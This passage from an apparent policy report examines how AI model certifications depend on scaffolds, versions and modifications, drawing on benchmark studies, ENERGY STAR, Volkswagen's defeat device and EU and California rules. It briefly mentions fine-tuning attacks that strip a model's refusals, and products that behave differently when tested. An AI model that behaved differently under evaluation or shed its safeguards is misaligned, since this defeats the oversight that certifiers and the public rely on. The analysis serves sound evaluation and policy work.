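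The predicted ranking was close to the real one. With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the rank correlation averaged 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match), and the prediction put about 90 per cent of pairs of agents in the right order. The scores were harder to predict. R², the share of the variation in scores that the prediction explains, fell from 0.90 when Ndzomga excluded one agent at a time to 0.65 when he excluded a whole scaffold. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, R² was below zero, so guessing the average score for every agent would have been more accurate.

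An "agent" in Ndzomga's study is a model already inside a scaffold, and Ndzomga tested whether such pairs keep their order when they attempt fewer tasks. Ndzomga did not test whether a model keeps its rank among other models when moved to a new scaffold, so the study does not show that a certifier can ignore the scaffold when a certificate only ranks models. Ndzomga does suggest that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. Starace's results partly support this, since Haiku's best Level 2 score is below Opus's worst, but Sonnet scored 19 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than Opus did with ReAct.

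Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested the two kinds of ranking separately. Their main data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results on nine benchmarks. It held 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, with different reasoning settings counted as different models. They estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

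reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/k + V(rest)/(t × k)]

Each V is a variance, t is the number of tasks and k is the number of scaffolds. V(model) is the spread between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V(model × scaffold) is the spread that arises because different scaffolds suit different models. The formula leaves out any effect a scaffold has equally on every model's score, because that effect does not change their ranking.

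Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability therefore becomes:

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/k]

For Online-Mind2Web, this raises the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. At 0.153, the scaffold term is about five and a half times as large as the lasting difference between models. Testing more scaffolds could therefore help a certifier rank models on this benchmark, but adding more browsing tasks would hardly help.

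Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models and between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking model–scaffold pairs. For pairs, the fit between a model and its scaffold counts as part of what the test is meant to measure, not as error. The higher reliability for pairs is the best statistical support for naming the scaffold in a certificate.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research from its code. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95 per cent interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Ndzomga's rank correlation nevertheless stayed above 0.90 on Online-Mind2Web with a whole scaffold excluded. Both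 findings can hold because the ranking of model-scaffold pairs can stay stable across tasks even if the ranking of models changes with the scaffold.

Hardy and colleagues could not tell whether models or scaffolds contributed more to the lasting differences in performance. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who also analysed the leaderboard, write that in some cases asking which scaffold is running makes nearly as much sense as asking which model is running.

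Most certificates need a score, because a ranking cannot establish a claim such as "passes at 70 per cent". Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Ndzomga advises against using the shortened tests for claims about absolute capability.

### Commercial coding agents

Companies put a great deal of work into coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR tested whether that work gives them an advantage over its own general-purpose scaffolds on its time-horizon tasks. *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (Jurkovic, 2026) compares Claude Code with METR's version of ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. Triframe is a more elaborate METR scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them and carries out the highest-rated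 one.

Neither commercial agent, Claude Code or Codex, did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When Jurkovic recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off at the original limit of 8 million tokens, but a preliminary run with 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

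Jurkovic's explanation is that people usually supervise these agents and answer their questions, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was there. The adapted versions of both agents were also somewhat rough, and the model OpenAI had tuned for Codex might have done better. A non-significant difference does not prove that the scaffolds are equal, and both models date from 2025. METR's earlier tests with other models did not show major improvements either.

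The best-known contrary figures come from CORE-Bench, where *The Harness Effect* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus scored 42 per cent in a minimal scaffold and 78 per cent in Claude Code. This is a second-hand account, and Vaughan's claim that the scaffold caused the entire 36-point difference needs checking against the original runs. If the figures are right, they are compatible with the high agreement Hardy and colleagues found on CORE-Bench Hard, because a scaffold that raises most models' scores by a similar amount does not change their order.

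*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found smaller differences in success. Pass rates for the same model in different scaffolds differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so two scaffolds with almost the same score can cost a customer very different amounts.

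The size of the gap may depend on whether the weaker scaffold lacks something the model needs. The Standard harness omits past reasoning, and Starace's ReAct lacked the search tool that the other scaffolds had. METR's scaffolds were general but capable, and the commercial agents gained little over them. Nobody has tested this explanation across many scaffolds, and it would not explain Haiku's 26-point difference with identical tools.

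### When a different scaffold changes the verdict

If a model scores differently in two scaffolds, the verdict changes only if the pass mark lies between the two scores. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter are far enough apart that many possible marks fall between them. With a mark of 80 per cent, Astra would fail at every reasoning setting in the Standard harness and pass at every setting in the Provider Adapter. With a mark of 60 per cent, Astra at maximum effort would pass in both, and the choice of harness would change only the score printed on the certificate.

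With a pass mark of 50 per cent on GAIA's Level 2, Opus would pass in all three scaffolds. With a pass mark of 70 per cent, it would fail with ReAct. It would pass with Planner-Actor-Rater only if the certifier left out the faulty runs, because counting them as failures puts its score at 69.8. GPT-5.5 would pass in all three scaffolds. A gap of 8 points or less between scaffolds, as in the coding study, matters only for a model close to the pass mark.

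Chance can also move a result across the pass mark. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in four scaffolds on 15 tasks, and one model's score varied by as much as 27 points between scaffolds. But when one test was repeated with identical settings, Sonnet's score rose from 73 to 87 per cent, a difference of two tasks. For a success rate p on n independently chosen tasks, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). At 75 per cent, that is about 11 points with 15 tasks and 2.5 points with 300. Before attributing a changed verdict to a new scaffold, a certifier should check whether rerunning the model in the old one could also change the verdict.

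Naming the scaffold may not be enough to determine whether a model passes. In a comparison of coding tools that Vaughan reports, Claude Code with Claude Opus scored 77 per cent with its default settings and 92 per cent with instructions that users had tuned. If the pass mark were 85 per cent, "Claude Opus in Claude Code" would describe both a pass and a fail. The certificate would have to state the scaffold's release, instructions and tools, how it handles long conversations, and the reasoning effort. It would also have to state the token limit, because a scaffold that spends 40 times as much per solved task may pass with a generous budget and fail with one that a customer can afford.

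For a dangerous capability, L is an upper limit, so a better scaffold can turn a pass into a fail. If the exercises tested hacking, the certifier could still use Heron's score of 40 in the common scaffold to compare Heron fairly with Egret, but could not use it to clear Heron's weights for sale in every product.

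## Product families and as-shipped tests in other industries

A manufacturer may sell one model of computer server in hundreds of configurations, with different processors, memory and disks. Testing all of them would be as impractical as testing every product built on Heron. Certifiers of such products usually test a few members of each product family and apply the result to the rest.

ENERGY STAR, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, has detailed public rules for doing this. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the requirements. EPA-recognised laboratories test the products, and EPA-recognised certification bodies issue the certificates.

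EPA published the current server rules, Version 4.0, in April 2023, and they took effect on 12 January 2024 (EPA, 2023). Desktops and laptops have separate rules. The current version, 9.0, became final in January 2025 (ENERGY STAR, *Computers Specification Version 9.0*) and took effect in October 2025 (EPA, *ENERGY STAR Certified Computers V9.0*, 2025). The desktop and laptop rules described below come from the final draft of the previous version, 8.0, which took effect in October 2020 (ENERGY STAR, *Computers Specification Version 8.0*).

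### What counts as one family

For servers, ENERGY STAR defines a product family as a group of machines that share one combination of chassis and motherboard. The machines must also:

- belong to the same model line or machine type;
- have the same form, such as rack-mounted or free-standing, or the same underlying design with only superficial mechanical differences;
- use processors from one defined series, or processors that fit the same type of socket;
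- have the same number of filled processor sockets as the machines tested;
- use power supplies that meet the efficiency limits at every required load.

If a manufacturer sells a two-socket server with either one processor or two, it must certify two families. They can share a base model name, but each needs its own ending, such as "-1P" or "-2P".

In the draft for desktops and laptops, ENERGY STAR allows two kinds of difference within a family. Some, such as colour, have no effect on the result. Others, such as the processor, memory and graphics chip, affect energy use, but EPA has listed them as acceptable. Members of a family can therefore perform differently, and EPA can use the list of permitted differences to work out which configurations to test.

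Power use can differ greatly between configurations of the same product. EPA's *Computer Desktops & Integrated Computers QP List* (2008) gives idle power figures of 39.9, 47.5 and 87.0 watts for one Acer model, the Veriton M420G. It has three figures because the model's configurations fell into three categories, and manufacturers had to report the highest-power configuration in each. A buyer who saw only the lowest figure would have expected the highest-power configuration to draw less than half the power it actually drew when idle.

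### Testing the worst case

Version 8.0 kept this approach. To certify a desktop or laptop family, a manufacturer tested the configuration with the highest power consumption in each category it wanted to certify. The category depends on the type of graphics and on a rough measure of processor performance, the number of cores multiplied by the clock speed in gigahertz. The reasoning is that if the configuration that uses the most energy stays below the limit, the others should too.

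This works without complications only if the limit is the same for the whole category. The Version 8.0 draft allowed machines with more memory to use more energy. ENERGY STAR gives a sample laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory a limit of 19.7 kilowatt-hours a year. By the same formula, the limit with 32 gigabytes would be 26.8. If the larger configuration used 26 kilowatt-hours and the smaller one 21 (both invented figures), the larger one would pass and the smaller one would fail, although it uses less energy. A manufacturer that tested only the configuration with the highest consumption would miss the failure.

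EPA guards against such gaps by holding manufacturers responsible for every configuration they sell with the label, including untested ones. A manufacturer can leave some configurations out of the certificate, but it must then give the certified ones their own identifier, such as A1234-ES instead of A1234. The worst case to be tested is then the worst of the certified configurations.

One exception applied to workstations, the powerful desktops that engineers and designers use. A manufacturer could certify a workstation with several graphics cards by testing it with only one, because the benchmark could not yet handle more, so the configuration that probably used the most power went untested.

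### Five server configurations

Servers are harder to represent with one worst case because EPA limits their efficiency, meaning the work they do for the power they use, and not just their consumption. Version 2.0 of the server rules required tests of five configurations. EPA set out their definitions in a marked-up text when it proposed to remove one of them:

| Configuration | Meaning in Version 2.0 | In Version 4.0 |
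|---|---|---|
| Low-end performance | The cheaper or slower end of the family | Kept, with the slowest eligible processor |
| High-end performance | The more expensive or faster end | Kept, with the fastest eligible processor |
| Typical | A machine in between that sells in high volume | Kept |
| Minimum power | The least hardware that can start and run a supported operating system | Dropped |
| Maximum power | The combination of parts, chosen by the manufacturer, that draws the most power | Dropped |

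Version 4.0 gives manufacturers less freedom to choose the remaining three. Processor performance is again the number of cores multiplied by the clock speed. The high-end machine must have at least 3 × sockets × cores × threads per core gigabytes of memory. With two 16-core processors that run two threads on each core, the minimum is 3 × 2 × 16 × 2 = 192 gigabytes. For the typical machine, the multiplier is 2.

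In a February memo, EPA (2016) proposed to drop the maximum-power configuration because its data had little value for setting the efficiency limits EPA was preparing for Version 3.0, and because it was usually the most burdensome configuration to test. EPA hoped that manufacturers would use the savings to test more families. Hanson (2016), EPA's manager for data-centre products, announced the final decision in April, as Version 2.1.

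The supporting figures come from *Request to remove the ENERGY STAR requirement*, a submission by The Green Grid, an industry group. The extra parts for a maximum-power machine cost about $11,400 for a low-end rack server and $24,000 for a mid-range one. Setting up and running the test took about two days and cost another $3,000 to $4,000.

The "maximum power" configuration also did not always draw the most power. In one pair of machines in The Green Grid's tables, the "maximum power" server peaked at 315 watts and the high-end one at 460. The manufacturer had apparently chosen a low-power processor and little memory for the "maximum power" server. A certifier who relies on a manufacturer to find the worst case may therefore end up testing a milder one.

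In most of the other pairs, the maximum-power machine did draw more power, but this did little to increase its speed. In one pair, both machines had the same processors, but the high-end machine had 256 gigabytes of memory, while the maximum-power machine had 768 gigabytes and 24 hard disks. Peak power rose from 493 to 734 watts, and the efficiency score for data compression fell from 66 to 37. The Green Grid concluded that the test added no meaningful information, because everyone could expect efficiency to fall when a manufacturer added parts that did not make the processor faster.

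This argument is good if the purpose is to learn how the family performs at its best. It is weaker if the purpose is to find a configuration that fails. The low scores suggest that heavily loaded machines are among the likeliest to miss an efficiency limit. Under Version 4.0, ENERGY STAR combines three scores into one:

efficiency = processor^0.65 × memory^0.30 × storage^0.05

Suppose that extra parts cut a server's processor score by 40 per cent and its storage score by 90 per cent, but raise its memory score by 50 per cent. These changes are hypothetical but similar in size to some that The Green Grid recorded with an earlier version of the test. The combined score would fall by about 28 per cent. A two-processor rack server that scored 40 in its high-end configuration would score about 29 with the extra parts, below the minimum of 30.4.

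The Green Grid acknowledged that customers might want configurations beyond the tested ones, and proposed letting manufacturers label those too, as long as the manufacturers remained responsible for meeting the requirements. EPA accepts this for additional memory, provided that it does not affect performance outside the memory tests and the machine meets all the other requirements. Dropping the test therefore means relying partly on the manufacturer's word instead of a laboratory measurement.

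A later dispute shows that the worst case depends on what the certifier measures. A commenter on Version 3.0 calculated that high-end configurations were significantly more efficient than low-end ones, and asked for separate limits. EPA refused in its *Draft 1 Version 3.0 Computer Servers Comment Summary*, answering that low-end machines that missed the common limit would not get the label. A certifier would test the high-end machine against a limit on watts, but may need to test the low-end machine, or a fast machine with too many disks, against a limit on efficiency.

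### Testing the product as shipped

Once a manufacturer has chosen the configurations, the laboratory must test them as shipped. For servers, ENERGY STAR applies this to both the hardware and the settings. Testers leave power-saving features unchanged and set software options to their defaults. They use the operating system that comes with the server or a representative one. If the server comes without one, they can use any compatible system. They must connect all the power supplies and may not direct extra air at the server in ways a normal data centre would not.

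These rules prevent a manufacturer from tuning a server for the laboratory and selling it with other settings. The manufacturer can still improve its score by changing the defaults, but then customers get the better defaults too. Testing a product as shipped is the opposite of elicitation, in which evaluators adjust the setup to find the most a model can do.

The defaults matter because customers' energy use depends on them. For a standard laptop, the Version 8.0 draft estimates yearly consumption in kilowatt-hours as:

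E = 8.76 × (0.25 × off + 0.35 × sleep + 0.10 × long idle + 0.30 × short idle)

Each word stands for the power in watts that the laptop draws in that state, and each number before it is the share of the year that EPA assumes the laptop spends there. The laptop is awake in both idle states, with the screen off in "long idle" and on in "short idle". ENERGY STAR's sample laptop draws 0.5, 1, 6 and 10 watts in the four states, which gives 35.7 kilowatt-hours a year. If its owner turned sleep off and the laptop spent that time in long idle, the same hardware that the laboratory tested would use 51.0 kilowatt-hours, or 43 per cent more.

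EPA does not certify changes that owners make later, but it has a rule for manufacturers that change the software at a customer's request. Large organisations often have their own standard software and settings installed before delivery. Under the Version 8.0 draft, the manufacturer must warn such a customer that the computer may no longer meet the requirements and encourage the customer to test it. The server rules also make manufacturers responsible for keeping certified machines within the limits after changes to firmware or other software.

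Even "as shipped" tests can leave out part of the product. Testers remove accelerator cards, such as the graphics processors that run AI models, before measuring a server's efficiency. They then measure idle power with and without the card and report the difference. A buyer can learn from this how much power the card draws when idle, but not how efficiently the server works with the card in use. EPA excludes servers that ship only with accelerators from certification.

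### Volkswagen's defeat device

Car manufacturers in the United States also certify vehicles in groups. EPA's emission rules for cars, in Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require the vehicles in a test group to meet the same emission standards and to have engines of similar size with the same number and arrangement of cylinders. The manufacturer tests the configuration it expects to have the worst emissions.

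Volkswagen's diesel cars passed these tests but polluted far more on the road. EPA's September 2015 notice of violation said that software in the cars recognised an emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but made them less effective in ordinary driving, when the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Such a mechanism is a "defeat device" under EPA's rules. The notice covered about 482,000 cars with two-litre engines, from model years 2009 to 2015.

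Neither as-shipped testing nor a better choice of representative configuration could have caught this, because the car in the laboratory had the same software as the cars in the showroom. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on public roads with measuring equipment on board. A week after the notice, EPA told manufacturers that it might add tests under other conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to encounter. The results of such tests are harder to compare than those from a fixed laboratory cycle, but the tests are more difficult for software to detect.

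### FCC approval of radio modules

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lets manufacturers certify a radio transmitter as a separate part. Once a Wi-Fi module is certified, laptop makers can build it in without certifying the radio again. Section 15.212 of the FCC's rules sets conditions that make the module behave in much the same way in any device. For example, the module must have its own shielding and power supply regulation, and the laboratory must test it outside any other device.

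The module's approval does not certify the laptop. Under the FCC's guidance on installing modules, the laptop maker remains responsible for every rule that the approval does not cover. The maker must still check the finished laptop, with the module installed, for unintended radio emissions from its other electronics. If the laptop has two approved transmitters that can operate at once, the maker must also consider the total radio energy the user receives from both, which neither module's own test could measure.

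ENERGY STAR has a similar rule for blade servers, thin servers that slide into a shared chassis and draw power and cooling from it. A manufacturer that ships a blade on its own must tell the customer that the blade counts as certified only in a chassis that can monitor temperature and control its fans.

### The evaluated configuration in Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Before an evaluation, the developer or another sponsor writes a security target, a document that identifies the product and version, describes the functions the evaluators will examine, and lists assumptions about where and how customers will use the product. The product's instructions must explain how to install it in the configuration the evaluators examined.

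The certificate applies only to the evaluated version in its evaluated configuration. Suppose evaluators examined a firewall with remote administration switched off, and a customer switches it on because its staff work from home. The firewall may still be secure, but the certificate is no longer evidence that it is.

Such a strict scope can also discourage useful changes. If the developer fixes a security hole, the certificate does not cover the repaired version, so a customer who must use certified products may have to choose between the certified version and the repaired one. To handle such cases, certification bodies have the developer describe the change and its effect on security. The body then decides whether the change is minor enough to add the new version to the existing certificate or whether evaluators must examine the product again.

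### When a family certificate is sound

These cases suggest four conditions under which a few tests can support a certificate for a whole family of servers or cars. The same approach could work for AI systems if they can meet those conditions.

The certifier needs a complete list of the ways members of a family can differ, with limits on each. ENERGY STAR allows limits such as "any processor of this series", but also the looser "any processor that fits this socket", which may cover a chip that goes on sale next year. EPA reduces this problem by requiring a test with the fastest eligible processor on sale in the family, so a faster one should need a new test.

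To identify the worst case in a family, the certifier must also know whether each difference raises or lowers the result. More disks draw more power, so testing the machine with the most disks covers the others. Efficiency is less predictable, because a faster processor tends to raise it and additional memory can lower the processor's part of the score. In one server that The Green Grid examined, the power drawn by additional memory outweighed the benefit of two more cores.

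The differences also must not interact strongly. A product with ten yes-or-no options has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. If each option adds a fixed amount to the result whatever the others are, 11 tests are enough, one of the basic product and one with each option added on its own. Those tests would miss a problem that appears only when two options are combined. The FCC requires two transmitters to be considered together because their combined effect can be too large even when each complies on its own. Where parts change each other's behaviour, even adding up their separate results would give the wrong answer.

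Finally, the manufacturer must control what ships, or the certificate will cover configurations that customers never receive. ENERGY STAR manufacturers set the defaults and mark the certified configurations, and EPA can buy labelled products on the open market and test them. Volkswagen also controlled what it shipped, and its test groups may well have met the other three conditions. Its certificates were wrong because the cars behaved differently during a test, so a certifier still needs some tests that the product cannot detect, even when all four conditions are met.

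## Families, versions and modified models in AI rules

ENERGY STAR can define a server family by its chassis, sockets and processor series. AI models have no comparable list of parts, so lawmakers and regulators have to decide how much a model can change before it becomes a different one. In the EU, a model usually still counts as the same model after its developer retrains it, gives it new tools or removes its filters, though the developer may have to assess the risks again. A company that changes someone else's model has fewer duties.

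### What counts as one model in the EU Code

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable general models, whose harmful effects could spread widely across the EU. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The European Commission's web page with the official text, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

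Under the safety chapter's glossary, one model can have many versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Heron's chat application and coding agent would therefore be two versions of one model, although they share the same weights. The glossary does not list system prompts or scaffolds, but its list only gives examples, so other differences can count too. Signatories must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The report includes the system prompt and describes the versions on the market, with any differences in their safeguards and risks.

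The meaning of "model" in the chapter depends on the task. When a signatory assesses a risk, the word covers all the versions that together create that risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions that many people use. For Heron, the assessment might have to cover the coding agent and a copy of it without refusal training or filters, to estimate the model's maximum capability, as well as the chat application, which most people use.

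When a signatory compares two models, "model" means a single version. Heron has different scores with and without a shell, so "Heron scores no higher than Egret" is unclear until someone names the version. The same reading applies to an exemption from the Code's rules on protecting models from theft, which a signatory can claim for a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download.

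### Similarly safe or safer models

A developer that releases a slightly altered model can avoid some duties by showing that the new model is no riskier than an earlier one. In the Code, the earlier model is a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. Every signatory must consider at least these four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

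Under Appendix 2.1 of the Code, a model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has the report.
- The signatory knows enough about its architecture, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a signatory's own models. For anyone else's model, the signatory needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
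- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A model from before July 2025 can therefore be the reference model without having had the full assessment. The risk is limited, because a new model qualifies only if it is about as weak as the reference model, and models from early 2025 are now far behind the frontier.

Appendix 2.2 has three conditions for the new model:

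- After working through the possible risks, the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks can be quick to run but must be state of the art. The signatory can disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
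- No known difference in architecture, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

The signatory must also leave a wide enough margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

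A new model that meets these conditions is exempt from four duties:

| Duty | Usual rule | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the signatory searches early and cannot appoint any | Not required |
| Access after release | Independent evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
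| Regular reports | The AI Office gets an updated report at least every six months on the signatory's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| Publication | The signatory publishes a summary of its report where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The signatory still has to identify the risks, run its own tests, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office why both models meet the conditions. But it can rely on the exemption without the office's prior approval, and without the outside testing and public summary that could reveal a mistake.

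Small gains could also accumulate. Suppose Heron's developer releases five updates, each one point better at hacking than the last, and compares each with the one before. Each update might pass, even though the fifth is five points better than the original. The Code is unclear on whether a model that used the exemption can become the next reference. Appendix 2.1 requires a "full" assessment, while Appendix 2.2 treats the exempt model's assessment as incomplete. A certifier who adopts a similar rule should compare each update with the last version that outside evaluators tested.

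### A new tool with the same weights

Suppose Heron's developer has assessed and released only the chat application, and now wants to give the same weights access to a shell. This would be a new version of the same model, but the developer may still need a new assessment. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable has been materially weakened. The measure's examples include a material change in capabilities through "access to additional tools". Because the developer is making this change deliberately, it must finish the full assessment before the new version goes on sale. It can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply.

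The developer could try to avoid outside testing by claiming that Heron with a shell is similarly safe to Heron without one. This claim would almost certainly fail for cyberattacks, because Heron with a shell can carry out an attack instead of describing one, which is a materially different way for the harm to happen. The Code also lists access to tools as a source of systemic risk.

The benchmark condition is easier to get around. On a written test about hacking, both versions would get the same score, apart from chance variation, because they have the same weights and the test doesn't use the shell. Practical exercises would show the difference (12 against 55 out of 100 in the earlier example). The duty to match the expected tools when testing (Appendix 3.2) is a reason to use the practical exercises. For a different risk, such as manipulation, the shell may make no material difference,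 and the exemption could apply.

The developer may also have tested Heron with a shell before releasing the chat application, because the assessment should cover planned products. If those results were acceptable, adding the shell later may not weaken the case. Treating many versions as one model therefore works best when the original assessment included stronger tools than the original product had.

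If a customer adds the shell, the developer has less control. A material change in how other companies build Heron into their products is also grounds for updating the report, but the developer can act only on changes it knows about.

### When a customer becomes the provider

A company that modifies another company's model may become the "provider" of the modified model, with a developer's legal duties. The AI Act does not specify when this happens. The European Commission gives its answer in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

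The Commission treats the original developer differently from everyone else. For the developer, a model's life begins with pre-training, the large training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the developer does to the model after that, even after release, counts as part of the same model. Heron's March retraining would therefore create a new model only if it involved a new pre-training run. The Commission chose this broad definition because it is hard to say where one model ends when developers compress models, merge their weights and train one model on another's outputs. In return, the developer must keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life.

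Another company becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission compares the computing power used in training:

C(modification) > C(original) / 3

For some large language models, the Commission accepts the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose Heron has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A customer who retrains all the parameters would reach it with about 6.7 trillion tokens, a third of the original data. P cancels out when the same parameters are trained, which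 is why the Commission made the threshold relative. With a fixed threshold, the same amount of new data could be enough to reach it with a large model but not with a small one.

Customers often don't know how much compute a developer used. If they can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The Commission also uses 10²³ FLOP as a guide to which models are general-purpose. An earlier working paper had suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The fallback can be much stricter than the normal rule. If a developer used 10²⁶ FLOP without disclosing it, a customer would become a provider at about 3 per cent of the original compute instead of 33 per cent.

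For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's documentation has to cover only the modification, including any new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk.

It can be unclear who made a modification, for example when a customer fine-tunes Heron through the developer's online service, because the customer supplies the data but the developer holds the weights. The European Commission decides such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

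The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. Fine-tuning Heron on 100 million tokens would use about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/67,000 of the threshold. Yet a short run can weaken a model's refusals, and the Code requires safeguards to withstand such "fine-tuning attacks". Because the compute test is only indicative, the Commission could argue that a small modification had significantly changed the systemic risk, but its guidance on modifications gives no example of this. Its guidance on which models are general-purpose is more flexible, with explicit exceptions for models that the compute threshold would wrongly include or exclude.

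### Prompts and scaffolds under the compute test

A new system prompt or scaffold requires no training, so C(modification) is zero and the customer can never cross the threshold this way. A scaffold that lets Heron try each task ten times uses more computing power, but only when the product runs. The European Commission does not discuss system prompts or scaffolds in its guidance on modifications or in its annex on counting training compute.

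The Commission does recognise elsewhere that the setup affects what a model can do. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model is not among the most capable, and the Commission strongly advises it to submit information such as the tools it expects the model to use and the length of text the model should handle. But safeguards cannot take a model out of the systemic-risk class, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk of a model that remains in the class.

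A customer who puts Heron in a new scaffold may be the provider of an AI system, and such providers have separate duties under the Act. If the system is high-risk, these include rules on substantial modification. But the customer does not become the provider of a new model, even if the scaffold makes Heron much better at hacking.

### Detecting a new model by its behaviour

Regulators want to know whether a modified model behaves differently, and training compute is only a proxy for that. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published a framework for using behaviour to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as new. It covers capability profiles, answers to individual test items, and proxies such as the compute used for fine-tuning.

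A capability profile describes how well a model does in each of several areas. If fine-tuning raised Heron's coding score from 60 to 75 and lowered its medical score from 70 to 55, the average would still be 65, but the profile would show that Heron had changed. A profile can only show changes in the areas it covers, so a certifier worried about hacking has to include hacking tasks.

Answers to individual questions can reveal changes that even a detailed profile misses. If two versions of Heron each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, they may fail on the same 30 questions or on 30 entirely different ones, in which case their results would differ on 60 questions. To allow for chance, a certifier could run the old version twice, count how many results differ between the two runs, and treat the new version as changed only if it differs from the old one on clearly more questions than that.

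Proxies are cheaper, and a company can calculate its fine-tuning compute before it starts. But two fine-tuning runs that use the same amount of compute can have very different effects, depending on the data.

Comparing behaviour could in principle also detect the effect of a new prompt or scaffold. Testers would have to run each product with its own prompts and tools, because comparing the weights alone would show no difference. Someone would also have to decide how large a difference makes a model new, and that threshold is no more obvious than the one-third threshold for compute. The Commission's guidelines rely on compute for now, although the Commission may later use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose.

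### Substantially modified models in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. This compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer.

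A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, though they do not have to involve any.

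The statute does not define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A developer could count new tools or a new scaffold, or it could count only retraining. Heron with a shell might therefore need a new report under one company's criteria but not under another's. The public can at least read the criteria and criticise them.

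SB 53 thus regulates the developer's own updates, which the EU's one-third test does not cover. The Code also covers those updates, but it requires the developer to act when the case for acceptable risk no longer holds, which may mean completing a full assessment instead of publishing a summary. Neither SB 53 nor the one-third test covers a customer who builds a powerful scaffold around someone else's model. SB 53's duties fall on companies that themselves use, or plan to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model.

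### Lower costs and hidden configurations

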